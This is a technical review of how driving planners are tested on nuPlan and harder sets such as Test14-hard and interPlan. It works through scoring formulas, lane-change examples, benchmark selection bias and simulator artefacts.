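# Testing learned driving planners under distribution shift and in interactive traffic

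## What a driving planner does and how it is scored

An automated vehicle has to work out what is around it, predict what other road users will do, choose a path and speed, and turn that choice into steering and braking. The planner chooses the path and speed. Several times a second, it recalculates where the vehicle should be over the next few seconds. Engineers long wrote planners by hand, as rules and formulas for scoring possible plans. Research groups and companies now train many planners on recordings of human driving or in simulation.

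Researchers compare planners using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of traffic scenes with a rule for scoring the driving in each scene. One of the most widely used is nuPlan, which the driverless-car company Motional began to release in December 2021. The best planners now score above 90 out of 100 on its standard test. It is much less clear whether a planner with that score would also cope with a blocked lane or a driver who refuses to give way. How well the score predicts this depends on which scenes the test contained, how the other vehicles behaved in them, and how the testers combined the results.

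### What goes in and what comes out

A lane change will serve as the example throughout. The ego vehicle, the one the tested planner controls, is in the right-hand lane of a city street behind a slow delivery truck. The ego vehicle's route turns left at the next junction, so it has to move into the left lane. A car in that lane is about 20 metres behind it and moving slightly faster.

A planner in nuPlan receives structured data about this scene instead of camera images. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists the inputs: up to two seconds of tracked positions for the surrounding objects, the ego vehicle's current and past motion, traffic light states, a detailed map with speed limits, and the route. The truck and the car behind are represented as boxes, each with a position, a heading and a speed. The planner returns a trajectory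 for the next eight seconds, which is a series of time-stamped positions and headings. A controller computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow it, and a simple model of a car's motion moves the ego vehicle accordingly. A tenth of a second later, the planner receives the updated scene and plans again, so the vehicle drives only the first tenth of a second of each plan.

The nuPlan scenes come from 1,282 hours of real driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024). The human drivers were told to drive naturally and safely. Software later labelled the other road users, using later frames as well as earlier ones, which makes their positions more accurate than anything a moving car could compute live. The team left out night driving and heavy rain because they would have made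 the labels less accurate. A planner that fails in nuPlan therefore does so despite nearly perfect information about where everything is, in daylight and mostly decent weather.

End-to-end systems instead produce a driving plan directly from raw camera or lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), so one network has to both detect the car behind and decide how to respond to it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes in this group the newer vision-language-action models, which build on networks that handle both images and text and use language reasoning to interpret the scene. Testing an end-to-end system in simulation requires a simulator that renders sensor data, which takes a lot of computing. Simulators that represent road users only as moving boxes are much faster, but they cannot test whether the system would have detected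 the car.

### Rules, imitation, practice and mixtures

A rule-based planner follows hand-written rules and formulas. The best-known example in nuPlan is PDM-Closed, which tries out several lane-following paths at different speeds and drives the one that does best on a close copy of nuPlan's score.

Imitation learning trains a planner to reproduce recorded human driving. Cheng and colleagues built PlanTF to do this with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and deliberately added no emergency brake or other rule-based correction. Diffusion Planner also learns by imitation, but it uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a trajectory step by step, and it predicts the movements of the surrounding traffic together with its own plan. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, report top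 closed-loop results for it without rule-based refinement.

In reinforcement learning, a planner drives in simulation and is rewarded for good outcomes. CaRL (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) is a large-scale planner trained this way with a deliberately simple reward.

Hybrid planners combine learned and hand-written parts, and PLUTO is the one that appears most often in the comparisons. Its network proposes several trajectories, each with a confidence. According to *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025), a rule-based module then simulates the proposals, checks them for comfort, traffic rules and time to collision, and picks one by combining the results with the network's confidence. *Reinforced Imitative Trajectory Planning for Urban Automated Driving* (2024) adds that PLUTO's training uses altered copies of the recorded scenes, such as copies with a road user removed,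 to keep the network from learning false causes.

These labels can be ambiguous. PLUTO's developers present it as imitation learning, while *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as a hybrid because of its rule-based check. When PLUTO avoids a collision, either the network or the check may be responsible. Karnchanachari and colleagues report that each of the four leading entries in the 2023 nuPlan competition also combined a learned component with something else, such as an optimiser or a collision check. Among end-to-end systems, the distinction between imitation and reinforcement learning has become less clear, since many now train first by imitation and then on rewards. Some developers use a benchmark's score as that reward, which makes later results on the same benchmark weaker evidence of how well the system drives.

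### One lane change, three tests

Suppose that the human driver in the recording moved over at once, ahead of the approaching car.

In an open-loop test, the ego vehicle follows the human's recorded path whatever the planner proposes. Once per second of the recording, the test software compares the proposed trajectory with the path the human then drove, and scores the differences in position and heading up to eight seconds ahead. A plan that would clip the approaching car loses few points if it lies close to the human's path, because the ego vehicle never executes it. A plan that waits for the car to pass before moving over can lose many points. If it puts the ego vehicle 10 metres behind the human's position five seconds ahead, it counts as a miss, because the limit at five seconds is 8 metres. A scenario scores zero if more than 30% of its plans miss.

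In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the plan. If the planner waits, the ego vehicle stays behind the truck and the next plan has to start from there. The simpler version of this test uses log replay, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. If the car behind eased off to let the human in, it eases off at the same moment in the replay, even if the ego vehicle is still behind the truck. If the ego vehicle moves over two seconds late, that car drives on into the space the ego vehicle now occupies, whereas a real driver would probably have braked.

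Reactive traffic is meant to fix this. In nuPlan's version, each simulated car keeps to the centre of its lane and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow their recorded paths, because their behaviour is harder to model. The car behind will now brake for the ego vehicle, but the formula ignores vehicles in the next lane, so a simulated car never makes room for a signalling vehicle or speeds up to keep it out. Hagedorn and colleagues point out that IDM cars ignore an attempt to change lanes and then brake too hard if the merging vehicle comes across anyway.

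The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two planners. Karnchanachari and colleagues compared UrbanDriver, an imitation-learned planner, with a simple rule-based planner that uses IDM to set its speed. On a scale from 0 to 1, UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in open loop and the IDM planner 0.30. In closed loop, the IDM planner led by 0.73 to 0.68 with log replay and by 0.76 to 0.67 with reactive traffic. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that the IDM planner may have an unfair advantage in reactive traffic, which follows nearly the same formula. That concern is reasonable, but it cannot explain the planner's lead under log replay.

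Cheng and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference between open-loop and closed-loop scores. They trained versions of one network with different inputs and tested them on 280 scenes. A version that received the ego vehicle's past motion scored 90 in open loop and 57 in closed loop with log replay, while a version that received only the vehicle's current position and heading scored 81 and 86. The first version had apparently learned to continue the vehicle's existing motion. In the lane change, a network like that drifts left because it was already drifting left, which matches the recording very well but does not depend on whether the gap in traffic is still there.

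When Cheng and colleagues had the ego vehicle retrace the human driver's recorded path, its closed-loop score was 94 with log replay but only 76 with reactive traffic. The human was responding to real drivers, and the IDM cars behave differently. A planner that scores 80 in reactive traffic has therefore beaten the recording, but not necessarily the human driver, who would have adapted to the IDM cars.

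### The closed-loop score, worked by hand

For each closed-loop scenario, which lasts up to 15 seconds, nuPlan computes eight values between 0 and 1. Four of them multiply the score and four go into a weighted mean. Karnchanachari and colleagues publish the weights, and Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, write out the version that divides by their sum:

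score = 100 × (NC × DA × DD × MP) × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 4·SL + 2·CF) / 16

| Term | Role | How it gets its value |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | multiplier | 0 after an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist; 0.5 after one with an object such as a traffic cone; otherwise 1 |
| DA, drivable area | multiplier | 0 if a corner of the vehicle goes more than 0.3 m outside the drivable area; otherwise 1 |
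| DD, driving direction | multiplier | 0 for more than 6 m against the traffic flow within a second; 0.5 for 2 to 6 m; otherwise 1 |
| MP, making progress | multiplier | 0 for less than 20% of the human driver's progress; otherwise 1 |
| TTC, time to collision | weight 5 | 1 if it always stays above 0.95 s; otherwise 0 |
| EP, ego progress | weight 5 | progress along the route as a share of the human's, at most 1 |
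| SL, speed limit | weight 4 | falls from 1 towards 0 with the size and duration of any speeding |
| CF, comfort | weight 2 | 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within set limits; otherwise 0 |

The thresholds come from nuPlan's competition documentation (2023). A table there lists a weight of 5 for driving direction, but the accompanying text and both papers treat driving direction as a multiplier.

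In the lane change, the planner lets the car go by, swings out sharply behind it and speeds up to make the turn. It hits nothing, stays on the road and keeps to the correct side, so all four multipliers are 1. It covers 80% of the human's distance, so EP = 0.8. For 3 of the 15 seconds it drives 1.115 metres per second (about 4 km/h) over the limit. The rules divide that excess by 2.23 metres per second over the full 15 seconds, so SL = 1 − (1.115 × 3) / (2.23 × 15) = 0.9. Time to collision stays above the threshold, so TTC = 1. The sharp swing breaks a comfort limit, so CF = 0. The weighted sum is 4 + 3.6 + 5 + 0 = 12.6, and dividing by 16 gives about 0.79, or 79 out of 100.

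If the time to collision had dropped to 0.9 seconds, even briefly, the planner would have lost another 31 points and scored 47.5. It would have scored 0 if it had touched the side of the passing car while straddling the lane marking.

The ego vehicle is at fault in a collision if it hits something stationary, if its front hits a moving road user, or if it collides sideways while it is across two lanes. It is not at fault if another car hits it from behind. This exception excludes many of the false collisions that log replay produces, but not the sideways ones, which happen during lane changes. The software records how much speed is lost in a collision, but the score ignores this measure of severity. A planner that stays behind a truck and covers only 15% of the human's distance gets a 0, the same score as one that runs over a cyclist. Only the separate terms of the score distinguish the two,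 and many comparisons report just the total.

### What the average leaves out

A planner's final closed-loop score is the plain average of its scores over all scenarios, so a small advantage on ordinary scenes can outweigh failure on every hard one. Suppose a test has 1,000 scenes, of which 20 (2%) are hard. Planner A scores 95 on every ordinary scene and 0 on every hard one, while Planner B scores 92 on every scene. A's average is 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 0 = 93.1, so A ranks above B. A's three-point advantage on ordinary scenes, which could come from smoother driving or more progress, keeps it ahead until hard scenes make up about 3.2% of the test.

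Real results show a similar pattern. The standard test set, Val14, takes up to 100 scenes from each of 14 types, such as lane changes, left turns and waiting for a pedestrian. The version used by Dauner and colleagues has 1,118 scenes. Their own PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed, averaged 92 to 93 on it but had an at-fault collision in about 2% of the scenes. That is roughly 22 collisions in less than five hours of simulated driving. A human driver would have far fewer on the road, though the comparison is too harsh because some of the 22 are surely artefacts of the simulation. We can't tell how many from the average score. Vehicles can appear right in front of the ego vehicle because they enter the simulation only once the recording car's sensors picked them up, and even the human drivers' own retraced paths fall about one point short of a perfect collision value.

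nuPlan also supports averaging by scene type, which helps when failures cluster in one type but not when the test never samples them. If a planner completed all 1,118 scenes without a collision, and the scenes were a random sample of driving, its true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 370 scenes at 95% confidence. But Val14 is not a random sample, because its quotas give a common type of scene no more weight than a rarer one.

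### What a stress test can change

A stress test makes the hard part of the test bigger on purpose. In the lane-change example, testers could change any of five things:

- the scene, for instance by putting a broken-down car in the left lane or filling the lane with traffic
- the behaviour of other drivers, so that the car behind speeds up to close the gap
- the place, by moving the manoeuvre to a city with other road layouts or with traffic on the left
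- the vehicle's response to commands, so that it steers a little less or a little later than the planner asked
- the look of objects, such as a truck with an unusual paint job, which matters only to systems that work from sensor data

Most of these changes cause a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a planner's training and those it meets in use or in a test. Karnchanachari and colleagues measured one by training UrbanDriver only on data from Las Vegas. With reactive traffic, it scored 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. The vehicle's response can affect the score even when the planned path is a human driver's. Cheng and colleagues found that, on a set of difficult scenes with log replay, the retraced human path scored 92 when the simulated vehicle followed it perfectly and 86 with nuPlan's standard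 controller. Small, realistic errors in the positions of other road users had less effect, lowering UrbanDriver's score from 0.67 to 0.64. A planner can also cause a distribution shift itself, when its small errors carry the vehicle into positions that no human driver in the recordings reached.

Changing the other drivers also raises the problem of interaction, where each driver's actions depend on what the other does or seems about to do. For example, when the ego vehicle edges left, the driver behind either slows down or doesn't, and the ego vehicle continues or drops back depending on the response. Log replay contains no interaction because the other vehicles never respond to the ego vehicle. IDM traffic contains a little, because a car will brake for whatever is already in front of it. Neither can show how well a planner negotiates a gap.

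How hard a traffic scene is to drive is separate from how unfamiliar it is to the planner. Dense traffic is hard even when the training recordings are full of it, so it involves no distribution shift. An empty street in Singapore is easy for anyone used to driving on the left, but unfamiliar to a planner trained in Las Vegas. When a stress test changes both difficulty and familiarity, a low score does not show which change caused it. The scene may also be too hard for any driver, since a full left lane may leave no safe way to change lanes.

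## The same planners in ordinary and rare scenes: nuPlan and interPlan

PDM-Closed is a useful planner to start with because we know what it can do. It follows hand-written rules, has no trained network, and can't change lanes. It still averages about 92 on Val14 in reactive traffic. Researchers have since built two harder test sets on nuPlan, Test14-hard and interPlan. PDM-Closed and most learned planners do much worse on both.

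### How PDM-Closed picks a trajectory

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built PDM-Closed around IDM, the car-following formula that also drives nuPlan's reactive traffic. IDM sets a car's acceleration like this:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the safe gap. The constant a is the maximum acceleration, and δ controls how sharply the car eases off near its target speed. Suppose a is 1 m/s², δ is 4, the target speed is 12 m/s and the safe gap is 10 metres. A car doing 6 m/s, 20 metres behind a truck, accelerates at 1 − 0.06 − 0.25 = 0.69 m/s². At the same speed, it roughly holds its speed if it is 10 metres behind the truck and brakes at about 3 m/s² if it is 5 metres behind.

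A planner that uses only this formula needs one target speed for every situation. Dauner and colleagues found that any single value made the car either too aggressive or too slow. PDM-Closed therefore tries several and compares them:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and takes their centre line.
2. It assumes that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction for the next eight seconds.
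3. It drafts 15 four-second trajectories with IDM. They combine five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centre line, one metre to its left and one metre to its right.
4. It simulates each draft with the same kind of controller and vehicle model that nuPlan uses, which shows where the car would really end up.
5. It scores the simulated drives with a formula very close to nuPlan's own.
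6. It extends the best one to eight seconds and drives it. If it expects that trajectory to end in a collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop instead.

The planner repeats most of this ten times a second. However, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAD-LAD* that the published code generates its paths only once, at the start of a scene, so a car that meets a blocked lane later never searches for another lane.

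Comparing drafts improves the score considerably on Val14, where plain IDM scores 77 and PDM-Closed scores 92. PDM-Closed scores 89 without the sideways positions, 88 without the range of speeds, and 86 without the forecast of other road users.

### Why 92 is possible without changing lanes

In the lane-change example, all 15 drafts stay behind the delivery truck because shifting a metre to the left does not reach the next lane. The ego vehicle would miss its turn. One would expect this to lower the planner's score on Val14, because Val14 has a scene type called "changing lane".

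In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) replaced PDM-Closed's emergency brake with a stricter one and ran the planner on the 70 scenes of that type. It averaged 94.3, compared with 92.4 over all of Val14. FlowDrive*, a mostly learned planner that can leave its lane, averaged 91.3 on the same 70 scenes.

In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) examined the scenes labelled as lane changes in which PDM-Closed scored below 90. The human driver had changed lanes in these scenes, but the route never required it. PDM-Closed lost points because it got stuck in pick-up zones, drove uncomfortably or went slowly.

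The scoring formula favors staying behind the truck. A planner that stays there and covers 80% of the human's distance loses about 6 points out of 100, while a planner that collides during the lane change loses all of them. Changing lanes therefore raises the expected score only if the risk of a collision is below about 6%. Dauner and colleagues mention the collision penalty when they acknowledge that PDM-Closed makes no lane changes, because attempts often ended in a collision between the two lanes.

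So PDM-Closed's score of 92 is good evidence that it can follow a lane smoothly and keep its distance, and that most Val14 scenes require little else. These skills are still worth testing, since UrbanDriver, which was trained on human driving, scores only about 50. But Val14 scores don't distinguish a planner that is merely good at following lanes from one that could drive across a city.

### Test14-hard and the problem of choosing by one planner's failures

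Cheng and colleagues, who built PlanTF, made a harder test by filtering. They ran PDM-Closed on 100 candidate scenes of each of the 14 types and kept the 20 on which it scored lowest, which gives 280 scenes. Hagedorn and colleagues later ran a large group of planners on both sets under identical simulator settings. These are some of their scores with IDM traffic:

| Planner | Val14 | Test14-hard | Drop |
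|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93 | 85 | 8 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 | 76 | 17 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules with a learned correction) | 93 | 76 | 17 |
| PLUTO (imitation with a rule-based check) | 87 | 76 | 11 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 83 | 68 | 15 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 77 | 59 | 18 |
| IDM alone (rules) | 77 | 62 | 15 |
| Human driver's recorded path | 80 | 69 | 11 |

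Every planner they tested did worse on Test14-hard. The comparison between planners is less trustworthy, because PDM-Closed's failures decided which scenes went in.

Suppose two planners, A and B, each fail 10 of 100 scenes, and 4 of those failures are the same. If the testers keep the 20 scenes on which A did worst, they keep all 10 of A's failures but only about 5 of B's. A then fails half of the test and B about a quarter, even though the two planners are equally good.

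PDM-Closed is planner A here. CaRL ties with it on Val14 and leads by nine points on Test14-hard, and some of that lead must come from the selection. Measuring how much would require a second hard set selected from CaRL's failures. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that the filter adds a bias specific to one planner. This bias can explain Diffusion Planner's 15-point drop only where that planner fails for the same reasons as PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed still beats PlanTF and Diffusion Planner on a test made of its own worst scenes, so the bias does not hide a strength of the imitation-trained planners.

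Ghosh and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty comes from abilities PDM-Closed lacks. Their planner, RAD, keeps PDM-Closed's basic method but searches for new paths at every step, considers neighbouring lanes and adds a library of recorded manoeuvres. RAD scored 80.5 on Test14-hard, against 75.2 for PDM-Closed. The two planners' scores on Val14 were nearly equal, at 92.3 and 92.1.

They conclude that most of the "hard" scenes were hard only for a planner that couldn't change lanes, and that RAD closes about half of the gap to human driving. The five-point gain solidly supports part of this, but the human comparison is weaker. Their human score of 86 matches what Cheng and colleagues measured on difficult scenes with log replay, while RAD's score comes from reactive traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues got 69 for the human path in reactive traffic, and both planners already score above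 that.

Refining a learned planner's trajectories with rules can also improve its scores. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists Diffusion Planner's scores in reactive traffic as 82.8 on ordinary scenes and 69.2 on hard ones. With rule-based refinement, they rise to 92.9 and 82.0.

### interPlan: adding the obstacles by hand

Filtering can only find hard scenes that somebody recorded. Scenes with crashes, roadworks and jaywalkers are rare in recordings and dangerous to stage, so Hallgarten and colleagues created them by altering real nuPlan scenes. The resulting benchmark, interPlan, was published in 2024 and has 80 scenes, ten of each of eight types.

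Five of the scenario types in interPlan add something to the road. The ego vehicle meets a lane closed by traffic cones, a crash, a parked vehicle it can squeeze past, a parked vehicle it can pass only through the oncoming lane, or pedestrians who step out at places such as bus stops. The pedestrians start walking when the ego vehicle approaches, so that it always has a chance to react. The crashed cars overlap in the data, which almost never happens in recordings, and a planner has to infer that they are not about to drive off.

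The other three types are lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic. interPlan moves the destination so that the route requires a lane change, or three in one scene. It also varies how other cars react to the ego vehicle. Conservative cars, which are nuPlan's usual IDM cars, brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while assertive cars ignore it until it has merged completely. Some scenes mix the two.

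The scoring starts from nuPlan's formula and changes it in three ways:

- The share of the required lane changes that the planner completes joins the weighted mean.
- A planner that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores 0 for the scene.
- At crashes and in the overtaking scenes, driving in the oncoming lane costs nothing, because there is no other way past.

Hallgarten and colleagues tested eight existing planners on the altered scenes without training them further on those scenes. The table shows four of the planners. IDM + MOBIL adds a rule for judging when a lane change is safe. DTPP uses a learned cost function to choose among sampled trajectories. GameFormer is a transformer that models how road users respond to one another.

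| Scenes | PDM-Closed | IDM + MOBIL | DTPP | GameFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, for comparison | 92 | 75 | 73 | 75 |
| **interPlan, all 80** | **42** | **31** | **25** | **11** |
| Construction zone | 18 | 21 | 18 | 0 |
| Accident site | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Jaywalking pedestrians | 48 | 66 | 44 | 48 |
| Squeezing past a parked vehicle | 74 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Overtaking through the oncoming lane | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
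| Lane change, light traffic | 62 | 71 | 40 | 0 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 62 | 21 | 36 | 20 |
| Lane change, dense traffic | 62 | 70 | 34 | 21 |

Of the eight planners, only DTPP scored above 0 at the accident sites. It changed lanes before reaching the wreck in at least one scene, while PDM-Closed stopped behind the wreck.

PDM-Closed did well at squeezing past parked vehicles because moving one metre to the side is often enough. Its score of 9 for overtaking comes from a single scene, the easiest of the ten, which had no oncoming traffic. PDM-Open, a small learned planner that receives no information about other vehicles, got past the same parked car by accident when it failed to follow a bend. With jaywalkers, PDM-Closed did worse than plain IDM, which scored 66. PDM-Closed checks only two seconds ahead for collisions, and in two scenes a crash was already unavoidable by the time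 the pedestrian came within that window. In another scene, it swerved past the pedestrians at speed instead of waiting for them.

PDM-Closed has no training data, so its 50-point drop can't come from unfamiliar scenes in the way a trained network's can. It fails because it lacks the manoeuvre or because its forecast is too simple. GameFormer's drop from 75 to 11 could come from the scenes' difficulty or their unfamiliarity, and interPlan offers no way to separate the two.

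### Sixty-two points for missing the turn

In the 30 lane-change scenes PDM-Closed never reached the goal lane. It scored 62 anyway, in light, medium and dense traffic alike.

A planner that stays in its lane can still score well because the new lane-change term is part of the weighted mean, not a multiplier. Such a planner gets zero for that term but can get nearly full marks for comfort, speed and distance to other cars. If the other weights are still nuPlan's, its score of 62 means that the lane-change term makes up at most 38% of the total weight. IDM + MOBIL reached the goal lane in 52% of the scenes but avoided collisions in only 80%. Its average over the three types is 54, eight points lower than that of the planner that stays in its lane.

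This scoring may be fair from a safety point of view, because a car that misses its turn and takes another route has harmed nobody, while a car that forces its way in might. But then the 62 reflects restraint and shouldn't count as skill at changing lanes. These three types supply more than half of PDM-Closed's overall score of 42. Judging whether a planner can merge requires looking at the goal-lane rate and the collision rate separately.

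### Scores from 2026

interPlan is still in use. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *GRID-Planner*, tested on it as recently as October. Three teams published overall scores in the spring that sit side by side with Val14 results in reactive traffic:

| Planner | Reported by | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Distelzweig and colleagues | 92.1 | 41.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | Distelzweig and colleagues | 82.8 | 25.8 |
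| PPO | Distelzweig and colleagues | 67.2 | 42.1 |
| PDM+PPO | Distelzweig and colleagues | 92.5 | 43.2 |
| FlowDrive* | Le Large and colleagues | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Le Large and colleagues | 94.2 | 54.1 |
| LAD | Ghosh and colleagues | 78.4 | 40 |
| RAD | Ghosh and colleagues | 92.3 | 72 |
| RAD-LAD | Ghosh and colleagues | 92.4 | 74 |

PPO, named after its training algorithm, is a planner that learned by reinforcement learning, driving against copies of itself. PDM+PPO drives like PDM-Closed unless all 15 drafts score zero, in which case PPO takes over. Distelzweig and colleagues write that PPO surpasses PDM-Closed on interPlan, but the difference is 0.4 points, and a single one of the 80 scenes is worth up to 1.25. The two planners reach nearly the same score with very different driving. PPO covers 70% of the reference distance, compared with 45% for PDM-Closed, but passes the comfort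 check in only 11% of the scenes, compared with 94%.

Mosaic runs PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* side by side. At every step it rejects any trajectory predicted to end in an at-fault collision, drives the better of those left, and brakes hard if none is left. It scored 29.8 at the accident sites, where both component planners scored 0. In at least three of the ten scenes, switching between them evidently took the car past the accident on a path that neither would have driven alone. However, more than half of Mosaic's lead over FlowDrive* comes from the lane-change scenes in medium and dense traffic, where it scored 62 and 63. PDM-Closed gets close to those scores by staying in its lane, so Mosaic may have done the same. Le Large and colleagues don't report how often Mosaic reached the goal lane.

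RAD's result is the most informative in the table. RAD scores 0.2 points higher than PDM-Closed on Val14, which is effectively a tie, but 30 points higher on interPlan.

RAD's 72 needs a caveat because Hallgarten and colleagues meant interPlan to test planners on situations they had never met, and Ghosh and colleagues designed RAD with interPlan's problems in mind. RAD can consider the oncoming lane, and it relaxes the penalties for leaving the road or driving against traffic when something blocks the way. On interPlan scenes outside the benchmark's own set, adding a term that favours trajectories ending closer to the destination raised the score from 84 to 90, and relaxing the penalties raised it to 93. Ghosh and colleagues cite RAD's good Val14 score as evidence against overfitting, but Val14 rarely requires these manoeuvres, so it couldn't reveal overfitting to interPlan. RAD's results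 show that a few well-chosen rules can handle much of interPlan, but not that RAD would cope with a type of scene beyond interPlan's eight that its designers hadn't thought of.

Combining LAD, a planner that builds on a language model, with RAD adds two points. That gain is equivalent to fewer than two scenes, so it only weakly supports the paper's claim that the language component contributes most in situations like these.

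### Low scores that the simulator caused

An obvious objection to all of this is that a planner can score badly because the simulation went wrong. Hallgarten and colleagues checked. They took the 51 Val14 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60 and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of the low score | Scenes |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle starts off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
| An object suddenly appears in front of it | 7 |
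| Simulated cars drive dangerously, for example through a red light | 8 |
| Pedestrians repeat their recorded path and walk into the ego vehicle's way | 6 |
| Merging cars fail to notice the ego vehicle in the next lane | 4 |
| Basic planner errors, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |

Of the 51 scenes, the 20 in the top two rows are plain simulation failures, and the 8 with dangerous traffic are hardly better. The collisions with pedestrians and merging cars are also partly artefacts. Only 13 scenes, a quarter of the total, clearly show the planner driving badly.

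Repairing all 28 faulty scenes would raise PDM-Closed's Val14 average by only 1 to 2.5 points. Faults could affect Test14-hard much more, because selecting scenes with low scores also selects faulty ones. If faults were as common among the candidate scenes for Test14-hard as in Val14, about one in eight Test14-hard scenes would be faulty, and they would account for roughly 4 to 10 points of PDM-Closed's 17-point drop. This estimate is rough, and CaRL's smaller drop limits it. A scene that every planner fails would lower CaRL's score just as much, and CaRL lost only 8 points in total.

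Le Large and colleagues found a similar pattern at the top of the Val14 ranking. Mosaic still had 16 at-fault collisions in 1,118 scenes. They judged 10 of them unavoidable for any planner, because the ego vehicle started in or just before a crash or because the recording contained objects that weren't there. In 2 more, the scoring blamed the wrong car, which leaves 4 attributable to Mosaic. They had an interest in excusing their own planner, just as Hallgarten and colleagues had an interest in showing that filtering Val14 doesn't work, but both groups found the same kinds of fault. Better driving therefore can't earn most of the last few points on Val14.

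The objection has less force against interPlan's low scores. PDM-Closed stops behind a wreck because it can't go around it, not because of a fault in the simulator. However, interPlan lacks a human reference. The recorded driver's path scores 15 because that driver never saw the added obstacles. Nobody has shown that a good human driver could complete all 80 scenes. Hagedorn and colleagues reran the lane changes with more realistic traffic and judged many of those in dense traffic infeasible.

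### What ten scenes per type can support

With ten scenes per type, one scene can move a type's score by up to 10 points. A planner that would get past one accident site in four has about a 6% chance of failing all ten, so a single zero doesn't prove that a planner never succeeds. We don't need the statistics for PDM-Closed, because its rules don't let it change lanes. We have no such explanation for the learned planners, whose zeros all come from the same ten scenes.

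The overall score is more reliable. For 80 independent scenes and an average near 42, the 95% margin is at most about 11 points either way. PDM-Closed's drop from 92 is far outside that margin, and so is RAD's lead over PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed, PPO, PDM+PPO and FlowDrive* all score between 41 and 45, which is too close to rank them. The true margin may be wider because the scenes cover only a few maps and traffic configurations, as Distelzweig and colleagues note. Separate teams get nearly the same score for the same planner, between 41 and 42 for PDM-Closed, but this shows only that the software is repeatable.

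More than one set of scenes now has interPlan in its name, so two interPlan scores are comparable only if they come from the same set. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) distinguishes between the official InterPlan, an "InterPlan10", and its own InterPlan-LongTail scenes.

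## Changing how the surrounding traffic behaves: SMART agents and BehaviorBench

interPlan puts obstacles on the road, but the cars around the ego vehicle still drive by the IDM formula. Several research groups have since changed the drivers instead. In some tests this moves a planner's score by a few points, in others it cuts the score by more than half, and the groups disagree about which planners IDM traffic favours.

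### Why an IDM car ignores a merging neighbour

The IDM formula, a × (1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²), depends on the safe gap s*, which has a formula of its own in the model's standard form:

s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here v is the car's speed, s₀ is a minimum gap, T is a following time, b is a braking limit and Δv is the speed at which the car is approaching the vehicle ahead. Distelzweig and colleagues list settings similar to nuPlan's: a target speed of 15 m/s, a minimum gap of 1 metre, a following time of 1.5 seconds, a = 1 m/s², b = 3 m/s² and δ = 4.

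In the lane-change example, suppose the car in the left lane is travelling at 10 m/s with an empty lane ahead. The gap term is practically zero, so the car accelerates at 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 m/s². When the ego vehicle signals and edges left, the car's acceleration doesn't change, because the formula's only inputs about other traffic, the gap s and the closing speed Δv, describe the vehicle ahead in its own lane. When the ego vehicle crosses the line 10 metres in front at 8 m/s, the safe gap becomes 1 + 15 + 5.8 = 21.8 metres, and the acceleration drops at once to 1 − 0.2 − 4.7 = −3.9 m/s². This is harder braking than the 3 m/s² limit in the settings. A human driver would have seen the merge coming and either slowed down or closed the gap.

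### Predicting traffic half a second at a time

SMART (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a traffic model that predicts the next half second of movement for every vehicle in the scene, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. Wu, Gao and colleagues built its vocabulary of movements by cutting recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and grouping similar ones. The version for nuPlan has 1,024 movements.

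For each vehicle, the network takes in the vehicle's earlier movements, the road around it and the movements of other vehicles within 50 metres, then assigns a probability to every movement in the vocabulary. It is trained to give a high probability to whatever the recorded driver did next. Wu and colleagues also add small errors to the recorded movements, which teaches the network to recover when a simulated car drifts off a normal path.

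Hagedorn and colleagues trained SMART on 150,000 nuPlan scenes and connected it to the simulator. Every half second, the model uses the last second of traffic to predict the most probable movement for each vehicle, which the vehicle then carries out. The car in the left lane can therefore respond to the ego vehicle before the ego vehicle crosses the line. But if 70% of recorded drivers would ease off in that situation and 30% would close the gap, the simulated driver always eases off. The software can also choose movements at random according to their probabilities, but Hagedorn and colleagues left testing this for future work.

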